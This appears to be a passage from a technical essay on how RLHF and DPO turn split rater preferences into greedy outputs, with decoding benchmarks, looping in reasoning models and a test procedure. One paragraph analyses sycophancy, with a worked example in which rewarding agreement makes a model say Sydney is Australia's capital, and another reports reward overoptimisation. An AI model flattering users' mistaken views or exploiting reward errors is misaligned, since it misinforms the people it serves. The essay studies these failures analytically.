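When $\kappa=1$ and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a 60/40 vote between them produces a model that gives them in a 60/40 ratio. The formula is also the ordinary RLHF optimum raised to the power $\beta/\kappa$, so the method is equivalent to applying a temperature of $\kappa/\beta$ to whole answers, which doesn't change their order. Slocum and colleagues count this as an advantage because the majority's favourite remains the most likely answer, but this holds only if the reference model's probabilities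 allowed it to be the most likely under ordinary RLHF.

The method, then, can't change the output at temperature zero when answers are one token long, but it can when they are longer, and the change isn't always an improvement. In the earlier two-token tree, 45% of the probability was on the branch with the preferred answer. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers lowers that to 34%, which takes greedy decoding further from the preferred answer.

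In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with a DPO version of their method at $\kappa/\beta=1.1$, then sampled 128 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems:

| Problems | One sample, DPO | One sample, Soft Preference Learning | At least one of 128 correct, DPO | At least one of 128 correct, Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
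| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. For a single answer, ordinary DPO did better at every level of difficulty. On multiple-choice tests, Soft Preference Learning made the models' confidence match their accuracy better while accuracy stayed about the same, as one would expect if raising the temperature doesn't change which letter is most likely.

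Preference matching, Xiao and colleagues' remedy, drops the pull toward the reference model and keeps only a variety bonus with a weight of 1. The optimum is then proportional to $\exp(r(y))$. In the example with answers A, B and C, that gives 8%, 23% and 69%, so C, the most preferred answer, is also the most likely, even though the reference model gave it only 5%. Unlike Soft Preference Learning, this method can therefore change a one-token greedy answer. But without the pull toward the reference model, the model starts to write unnatural text. The practical version applies the rule only to answers that are likely enough under the reference model, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

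The experiments trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on Anthropic's preference data, then measured the KL divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split probability between two answers. For Llama at $\beta=1$, the divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 under the modified version. For OPT at $\beta=0.1$, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The drop was smaller for Llama at $\beta=0.1$, from 1.53 to 1.33.

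In the first of those comparisons, the method also lengthened the average answer from 108 to 254 tokens and lowered the reported entropy from 1.05 to 0.79. The drop in entropy is odd for a method that rewards variety. The answers may have grown because longer answers are less probable and so earn a larger bonus. The target was the reward model's split, so a good score doesn't mean the model matched actual people.

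Neither method can keep a 60/40 split at temperature zero.

### A winner that few people put first

With three answers, even "the majority's favourite" can be misleading. Suppose raters rank P, Q and a middling answer M as follows, and always choose according to their ranking:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | P | M | Q |
| 45% | Q | M | P |
| 10% | M | P or Q, equally often | the other |

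One rater in ten ranks M first, but M beats P by 55% to 45% because everyone who puts Q first also ranks M above P. M beats Q by the same margin, and P and Q tie. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly, with M's reward 0.2 above the other two. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives M 79% and P and Q about 11% each, so sampling at temperature zero always returns M.

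That may be a good compromise or a bad one. Suppose each rater values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, the two large camps value M at $u$, and M's own supporters value both P and Q at 0. M's average is then $0.1+0.9u$ and P's is 0.45, so M is the better answer if $u$ is above 0.39. The rankings are the same whether $u$ is 0.8, where nearly everyone is content with M, or 0.1, where nine raters in ten think it hardly better than the worst option.

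### What comparisons can identify

If all raters share the same rewards and choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, enough comparisons reveal every difference in reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when raters' rewards differ, anonymous comparisons cannot determine the average reward, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose everyone in one population prefers answer $a$ to $b$ by a reward gap of 0.4, while in another, 82% prefer $a$ by a gap of 1 and 18% prefer $b$ by a gap of 6. In both, $a$ wins 60% of comparisons, so at $\beta=0.1$ RLHF gives $a$ a probability of about 98%, and greedy decoding always returns it. But in the second population the average gap is 0.26 in favour of $b$, and training on the average reward would have given $b$ a probability of about 93%.

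One can object that averaging rewards treats consistency as strength of preference. A gap of 6 under Bradley–Terry means that a rater picks $b$ more than 99% of the time, but someone can be that consistent about a thing they barely care about. Shirali and colleagues reply that a weighted sum of people's rewards is the only kind of aggregate that gives the same best policy under every set of rewards that fits the data, and that equal weights are the natural choice.

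They show that DPO follows a different rule, based on an answer's Borda count, which is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. With enough data, the higher an answer's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference model. Their example is a summary that can be long, medium or short, with three equally common types of reader. The last two rows below use the tilted-distribution formula with $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities.

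| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type B | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Optimum that DPO approaches | 32% | 36% | 32% |

The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the other two. Someone sampling from the DPO model would hardly notice the lead, but at temperature zero every reader gets the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward.

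The Borda count also depends on which alternatives were in the dataset. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which of two *other* answers DPO ranks higher. More data from the same source wouldn't correct this.

They found the same instability in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count put the third of four options first, although no political group ranked it higher than second. The average reward favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in the mix of alternatives gave the Borda count a different winner. (This was a calculation from survey answers, with no language model involved.)

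A developer can partly correct DPO's objective if each comparison comes with a second one from the same rater. If every type of rater gives feedback on every pair of answers, there is a loss with the right optimum, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people can lose from an alignment method by its distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population. The bound depends on $b$, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better (the paper writes it as $\beta$, but it isn't the KL coefficient). If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $b/2$. At $b=10$, people in the worst case get at most about a fifth of the average utility they could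 have had.

RLHF does worse than that. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about $b$, and with one it can grow exponentially in $b$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in head-to-head votes, has a distortion of about $b/2$ with or without the limit. In the example above, however, Nash learning without a KL limit would also always return M rather than P or Q, because M wins every vote.

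*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model writes. If the two distributions are the same and the developer clips extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $b$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they differ, distortion also grows with the largest log ratio between them.

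The classic RLHF recipe roughly meets the first condition, since labellers compare answers from the fine-tuned model that then serves as the reference, but public datasets that mix answers from many models don't. The guarantee covers the average utility of sampled answers, so a policy's most likely answer can still be poor even when its average is good.

### A taste for familiar text

Even raters who agree can reward the wrong thing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar, predictable text, whatever its other merits. They call this typicality bias.

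They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score and asked whether the answer that a base model found more probable per token was also the one rated more helpful. It tended to be. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, depending on the base model. (Typical answers may also be clearer, which a correctness score wouldn't pick up, so some of this could be good judgement.)

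To see what the bias does to training, write the measured reward as true quality plus $w\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The optimum's most likely answer is then the one with the largest

$$r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+(\beta+w)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The bias adds to the reference model's influence, and a smaller $\beta$ can't remove that addition. The estimates of $w$ were 0.57 and 0.65. In the example with A, B and C, without the bias, the best-liked answer, C, becomes the most likely once $\beta$ drops below 0.68. With $w=0.57$ that threshold falls to 0.11, and with $w$ above 0.68 no value of $\beta$ makes C the most likely answer.

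Those figures hold for one-token answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated $w$ from the average log-probability per token but used it in a formula for whole answers, which overstates the effect on long answers. For 200-token answers, the equivalent weight on the total log-probability would be 0.57/200, or about 0.003. A weight that small hardly matters when $\beta$ is 0.1, but it does when $\beta$ is 0.001.

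*Verbalized Sampling* emphasizes prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request for a joke about coffee, where a bias toward typical answers breaks the tie. The bias makes samples less varied, but it doesn't change the greedy answer, because the reference model's most likely answer already wins exact ties. At temperature zero, the bias does harm when a less typical answer is better.

The proposed remedy is to ask the model for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. It also works with greedy decoding, in the sense that the most likely reply is now a list the user can choose from.

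### Length, agreement and overoptimisation

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF made over a supervised model. Whether such an error changes the greedy answer depends on $\beta$. If each extra token lowers an answer's reference log-probability by half a nat, the token must add 0.05 in reward to offset this at $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.005 at $\beta=0.01$. A reward model that over-rewards length by 0.01 per token therefore doesn't change the most likely answer in the first case but pads it in the second. During greedy decoding, the padding appears where the answer was already complete, because the end marker is no longer the most likely token there.

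Rewarding agreement with the user can do harm even when answers are short. Sharma and colleagues reported, also in 2023, that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. Suppose a user mentions that they think Australia's capital is Sydney, and that unbiased training would have left the model at 80% for Canberra and 20% for Sydney. Suppose also that the reward includes a bonus of 0.3 for agreeing, enough to win 57% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. At $\beta=0.1$ this multiplies the odds of Sydney by 20, raising its probability to 83%, so greedy decoding always answers Sydney instead of Canberra. Asking more raters wouldn't fix this, because they share the bias.

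More data does shrink random errors, but optimisation still favours answers whose remaining errors raise their reward. If 100 answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and their rewards have normally distributed errors, the one with the largest error in its favour becomes the most likely. That error averages 2.5 standard deviations.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this overoptimisation in a classic 2022 paper. They used one large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Once the large model's score starts to fall, people may like the greedy answer less than the one it replaced.

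### When one answer has to do

One reply to the complaints about divided raters is that a user who asks one question usually wants one answer, and the majority's answer is often the right one. This reply is strong for questions with a correct answer. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognising the correct answer, a majority of 101 raters is right 98% of the time. A model that reproduced the 60/40 split would be wrong in 40% of its samples for no benefit. Slocum and colleagues concede this. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, but much of that disagreement may be noise, and overweighting the majority then works like taking a vote. The argument fails when raters share a misconception.

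The argument for always giving the most preferred answer has some force for questions of taste as well. If 60% of users like one answer and 40% like the other, always giving the first pleases 60% of them. Sampling the answers in those proportions pleases only 52% on average ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), because users sometimes get the answer they don't like. But always giving the first answer disappoints the other 40% every time they ask, and it makes the model useless for simulating a survey or supplying a range of ideas. Asking a clarifying question or setting out both options would usually work better than either policy.

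Preference data rarely records whether a question is about fact or taste. A 60/40 vote looks the same whether raters were guessing at a fact or reporting a stable preference, and RLHF sharpens both equally. Showing each rater the same comparison twice would help separate the two cases, because raters who are guessing change their choice more often than raters with a settled taste.

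## How greedy output compares with sampled output, and how to test it

With chat models, greedy decoding usually beats an average sample on mathematics and code, but the difference tends to be small in open-ended chat. In reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself. None of these comparisons shows that preference training made the greedy answer rank first. Testing that requires comparing the particular model with its checkpoint from before preference training.

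### Greedy and sampled scores

Early RLHF researchers mostly judged their models at low temperature, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their Reddit summaries in 2020. Rafailov and colleagues varied the temperature when they compared DPO with PPO on summarization. PPO did best at temperature zero, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 57% of the time, compared with about 61% for DPO. At high temperatures, PPO's performance fell to roughly that of the untuned base model.

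While training Llama 2 Chat in 2023, Meta's researchers noticed that later RLHF versions kept giving the same answer to factual prompts, such as a request for a country's capital, as the temperature rose. On creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, a higher temperature still produced varied answers. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling should therefore matter less for factual prompts.

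*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy and sampled output from seven chat models on a range of benchmarks. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and between 16 and 128 times at $T=1$. In the table, the first number is the greedy score and the second is the average sampled score.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
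|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 49.6 / 50.1 | 80.1 / 75.2 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8 / 29.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 34.9 / 35.0 | 42.8 / 40.9 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 / 19.1 | 23.7 / 16.1 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.4 / 13.0 | 12.5 / 12.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

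Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark judged the same way as AlpacaEval, but it leans toward difficult technical requests. MMLU-Redux has multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K has school math problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

The gap is widest on HumanEval, where sampling reduced the number of correct programs from Llama-3-8B by nearly half. That makes sense, because one bad token can break a program and sampling can pick one at any step. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.5% chance of being a fatal error, only 37% of samples avoid one. Song and colleagues also sampled without cutting off improbable tokens, so a lower temperature or a cut-off would probably have narrowed the gap.

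On multiple-choice questions, greedy and sampled scores differ by only a few points. One of these differences is doubtful because the paper gives Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU-Redux as 64.4 in one place and 61.0 in another. The sampled average is 61.7.

On AlpacaEval, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling seems to make little consistent difference, although Song and colleagues describe it as the exception where sampling wins and suggest that its simpler, more open-ended requests are the reason. Six of the seven models scored higher with sampling, but for five of those six the lead was about one standard deviation of the sampled runs or less. Llama-3-8B scored 2.4 points higher with sampling, and Mistral scored 2.4 points lower. On the creative tasks in WildBench, a set of real user requests, two of the three models tested scored almost the same either way, while the third, Qwen2-7B,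 scored 39.6 with greedy decoding and 31.4 with sampling.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of preference training by comparing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with versions further trained with DPO or a related method. On several benchmarks, scores varied less across sampled runs after this training, as one would expect from a lower branching factor. But two of the methods, KTO and SimPO, lowered the model's MMLU score.

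One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to read answers as well as score them. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the problem asks how many he can miss before the cost per class attended exceeds $10, the most his parents will accept if they are to sign him up again. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, which is correct, while 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning. But the greedy solution calculated that each class costs $6 and then subtracted 6 from the ten classes, which gave the right number only because he also needs to attend 6 classes. An answer checker would mark the greedy output correct even though the model apparently doesn't know how to solve the problem.

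The 2026 results follow a similar pattern, with some exceptions among reasoning models:

| Model | Task | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Writing out tree-structured expressions and recovering them | 35.7% | 30.7% at T = 0.4, 13.9% at T = 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% at T = 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Logic questions (ProsQA) | 95.0% | 97.2% at T = 0.6 |
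| Qwen3-32B, compressed to 2 bits | Reasoning problems | 60.6% | 65.0% at T = 0.6 |

The first row comes from *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), where sampling reduced accuracy more on deeper expressions. As temperature rose from $T=0$ to $T=1$, accuracy on the deepest expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, but on shallow ones it stayed between 53% and 63%. This fits the idea that small errors add up over many dependent steps.

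The next two rows are from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026). The distilled model's gain from sampling is 2.2 points with a reported spread of 1.6, so it could easily be noise. The decoding method can't change that model's answers much, because three samples from it all gave the same answer on 93% of questions, compared with 75% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Greedy decoding also does better on questions about images. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compared it with sampling methods on three benchmarks and three small models, and sampling scored higher only once, by 35.67% to 34.78%. Greedy decoding also beat beam search, which searches more widely for the most probable string.

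### Why reasoning models loop

The compressed Qwen model in the last row of the table did worse with greedy decoding partly because it looped. According to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 28.8% of its greedy answers contained a loop, compared with 18.0% at a temperature of 0.6, and its greedy answers were 40% longer on average. Compression had damaged this model, so those rates don't apply to the original. A smaller model compressed in the same way looped on almost every answer at both temperatures.

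Ordinary reasoning models loop too. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times.

| Model | Answers that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
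| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

OpenThinker3 was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's output. If it had learned perfectly, it would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues attribute its extra loops to errors in learning. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

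In the main mechanism they propose, a student that is unsure of the correct next step ends up repeating itself. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. The student can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct, so it gives each one 14%, which makes restating the most probable choice at 30%. Under greedy decoding, the student restates, reaches the same decision and restates again. For the same reason, the most likely string can be a wrong answer when the correct answer's probability is split among different wordings.

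To check this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a puzzle with those proportions, in which a path leads to a junction with five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, worse than the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random, because the model kept returning to the start. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, sampling at $T=1$ reached the goal 72% of the time, but the average path was 67 tokens long, compared with about 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. They call temperature a stopgap because it gets the model out of the loop without making the correct step any more probable.

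Loops can also start when a model has learned the task almost perfectly. In a second puzzle, the training examples showed random choices among the five branches until the goal was found. The trained models slightly favoured some branches over others, and tended to favour the same ones on every return to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same branches, and solved only 44% of puzzles, compared with about 99% when sampling. Changing the training examples so that they slightly favoured untried branches removed the loops, and greedy decoding then succeeded every time.

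Once a loop begins, repetition tends to strengthen it. The longer the models in the study had been repeating a passage, the higher the probability they assigned to continuing it. In the first puzzle, one training example in a thousand containing a loop was enough to produce this effect.

The puzzles are far simpler than real reasoning, but one test on a real model supports the first mechanism. When OpenThinker3-1.5B was about to enter a loop, Pipis and colleagues gave its unfinished text to QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B continued it with greedy decoding and made progress, so the text itself hadn't made a loop inevitable.

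It is unclear whether more reinforcement learning would reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some reinforcement learning on top of distillation, looped about as often as the version without it. This comparison covers only one pair of models and a small amount of reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of heavier training. Ordinary chat models from the Qwen and Phi-4 families rarely looped, probably because their training data contains less backtracking and restating.

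### What developers advise

Developers of reasoning models have mostly advised against temperature zero. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3 in thinking mode and warns users, "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can cause worse answers and endless repetition. The model card on NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page has the same warning. Pipis and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B pages as recommending a temperature high enough to avoid loops. Suggested values usually range from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

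The advice changes between versions and isn't always consistent within one. The model card for the later Qwen3.6 suggests a temperature of 1 for reasoning tasks, even with thinking mode off, and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that two sections of the card give conflicting recommendations.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, gives the more traditional advice. Its *Temperature* page recommends low temperatures for tasks with a correct answer and treats repetition as a sign that the temperature is too low.

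Several of the largest developers have now removed the temperature setting. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised leaving the temperature at 1 because lower values could cause loops or worse reasoning. By July 2026, Google had deprecated the setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature the user sends, and later generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page confirms that this model ignores the setting. For more predictable output, Google recommends writing explicit rules in the system instruction, which changes the model's probabilities but not how it chooses from them.

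The clearest accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's temperature restrictions come from other companies' documentation. LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models, warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature. A table compiled by users on OpenAI's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature, although GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. The restriction was milder about nine months earlier, when Anthropic's *Release Notes* from August 2025 told users of Claude Opus 4.1 only to avoid setting both temperature and top-p, a cut-off on improbable tokens.

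A request to one of these models with the temperature set to zero may succeed even though the setting had no effect. Identical answers on ten runs don't rule that out when the model gives one answer a very high probability. A better check is to repeatedly request something with many equally good answers, such as a random word, and see whether the results vary.

Independent evidence on Gemini suggests milder problems than Google warns of. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code that builds 3D models, found no clear difference in quality between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. But at temperature zero, the Flash models' hidden reasoning grew much longer, and Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per task. Comparing only the quality of Flash's answers would miss the extra reasoning.

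### Why temperature zero can vary

A model may give different outputs on repeated runs at temperature zero, although Cohere's documentation says the output will always be the same. In *3DCodeBench*, the Gemini models' final outputs were nearly identical across such runs, but their hidden reasoning differed.

The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can swap them, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

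In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

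Cohere warns that a provider's updates to the model or the software that runs it can break reproducibility even when the user fixes the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator.

### A test on one prompt

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities and to its reference model can check directly whether preference training changed the greedy answer. The test requires a prompt, ideally one that wasn't in the training data, with a preferred and a rejected answer.

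1. Run greedy decoding about ten times and keep all the different outputs. Turn off any repetition or presence penalty, since these can change which token comes first.
2. Give the greedy, preferred and rejected answers to the model one at a time, and add up the log-probabilities of their tokens at $T=1$, including the end marker.
3. Follow the preferred answer token by token until the first place where greedy decoding would choose something else. Record the preferred token's rank and how many nats it is behind the top token.
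4. Draw 100 samples at $T=1$ and group them by meaning. Whoever does the grouping shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.
5. Do all of this again on the reference model, with the same prompt format.

For example, suppose a user writes that their sourdough starter smells of nail-polish remover and asks whether to throw it away. The preferred answer begins "No, don't throw it away" and explains that the starter needs feeding. The rejected answer recommends starting again. The numbers in this example are invented.

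| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the greedy answer | throw it away | keep it |
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −83 | −74 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −49 | −58 |
| Where the preferred answer leaves the greedy path | token 1 | token 3 |
| Rank and gap of the preferred token there | 2nd, 0.6 nats | 3rd, 1.7 nats |
| Samples that advise keeping it | 34 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
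| Samples that advise throwing it away | 58 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Samples that do neither | 8 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

Nine of the trained model's ten greedy runs were identical, and the tenth differed in one phrase near the end. This difference doesn't affect the result, because all ten gave the same advice.

Training raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 9 nats, making it about 8,100 times more probable. It is still 16 nats below the rejected answer, so this prompt would count as a failure in a ranking-accuracy test. But the greedy answer now gives the advice people prefer, in the model's own words.

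The third step shows where the change happened. In the reference model, the preferred answer left the greedy path at the first token, where "Yes" had 55% and "No" had 31%. The trained model starts with "No", and the paths now split at the next word, where "your" has 46% ("No, your starter is fine") and "don't" has 8% ("No, don't throw it away"). The gap where they split has grown from 0.6 to 1.7 nats, but both phrasings now give the same advice. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the two paths differ in meaning, so one can check by inserting "don't", letting the model continue greedily, and reading the result.

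The samples measure how consistently the model expresses the same view. Counting word-for-word matches would not work, because even the greedy answer, with a log-probability of −21, would appear less than once in a billion samples.

With 62 of 100 samples advising the user to keep the starter, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{100}}\approx 0.049$$

and a 95% interval is about 10 percentage points either way. The rise from 34 to 62 is 28 points, give or take 13, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose instead that none of the 100 samples had contained some particular mistake. The true rate could still be about 3%, because a mistake that occurs 3% of the time is absent from 100 samples about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$). Bringing that limit down to 0.3% takes about 1,000 samples without the mistake.

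One acceptable greedy answer doesn't show how often sampling yields an unacceptable one. In this example, the greedy answer is always to keep the starter, but more than a quarter of the sampled answers are to throw it away. Running greedy decoding another hundred times wouldn't reveal that. If users will get sampled answers, the tester has to draw samples at the same temperature.

For reasoning models, estimating an answer's probability takes an extra step, since it depends on the reasoning before the answer. One can sample many reasoning traces, calculate the answer's probability after each, and average the probabilities (not their logarithms). A rare trace can contribute most of the average, so the estimate may be poor with few traces. One can still group final answers by meaning, as with other models.

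### From one prompt to many

A result on one prompt is weak evidence about a model, so the test should cover a varied set. The most useful measure is how many greedy answers improved and how many got worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters judge whether the greedy answers to 200 prompts are acceptable before and after training. They find that training made 46 unacceptable answers acceptable and 12 acceptable answers unacceptable. The other 142 kept the same rating, even if their wording changed.

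That is a net gain of 34 prompts, or 17 percentage points (95% interval about ±7 points). The 12 that got worse are worth examining closely because they could include a whole category of prompts on which the training went wrong, such as those where raters share a misconception.

Testers should also sort prompts by kind before averaging the results. The comparisons by Song and colleagues suggest that, even for the same model, a set of mostly programming tasks will favour greedy decoding much more than a set of casual questions.

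### When token probabilities are not available

Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, and some return them only for the few most probable tokens. A short list is enough for the third step if the preferred token is on it. A tester who gets no probabilities can run greedy decoding if the service allows it, and otherwise sample answers and group them by meaning. If the service ignores temperature, the samples come from whatever setting the provider uses. The most common meaning among them is an estimate of the model's most probable answer, which may differ from what greedy decoding would return.

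Samples can also be used to estimate some of the missing probabilities. If 64 of 100 answers begin with "No" at $T=1$, the probability of that opening is about 64%, with an error of about 10 points. This quickly becomes impractical beyond the first few words, since hardly any samples will share a longer opening. With some models, a tester can supply the start of an answer and sample continuations to study a later decision in the same way. Google no longer allows this from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward.

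Asking the model which of two answers is better doesn't replace these measurements, because a model can pick the better answer when shown both and still hardly ever write it. Asking it to estimate its own probabilities has a similar weakness, since instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution that they fail to sample from.

The reference model is the hardest thing to replace, because companies seldom release it for their commercial systems. An earlier public version of the same product is a poor substitute, since it may differ in pretraining, data and size as well as in preference training. Open models with published checkpoints from each training stage, such as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, are better for studying what RLHF changed.
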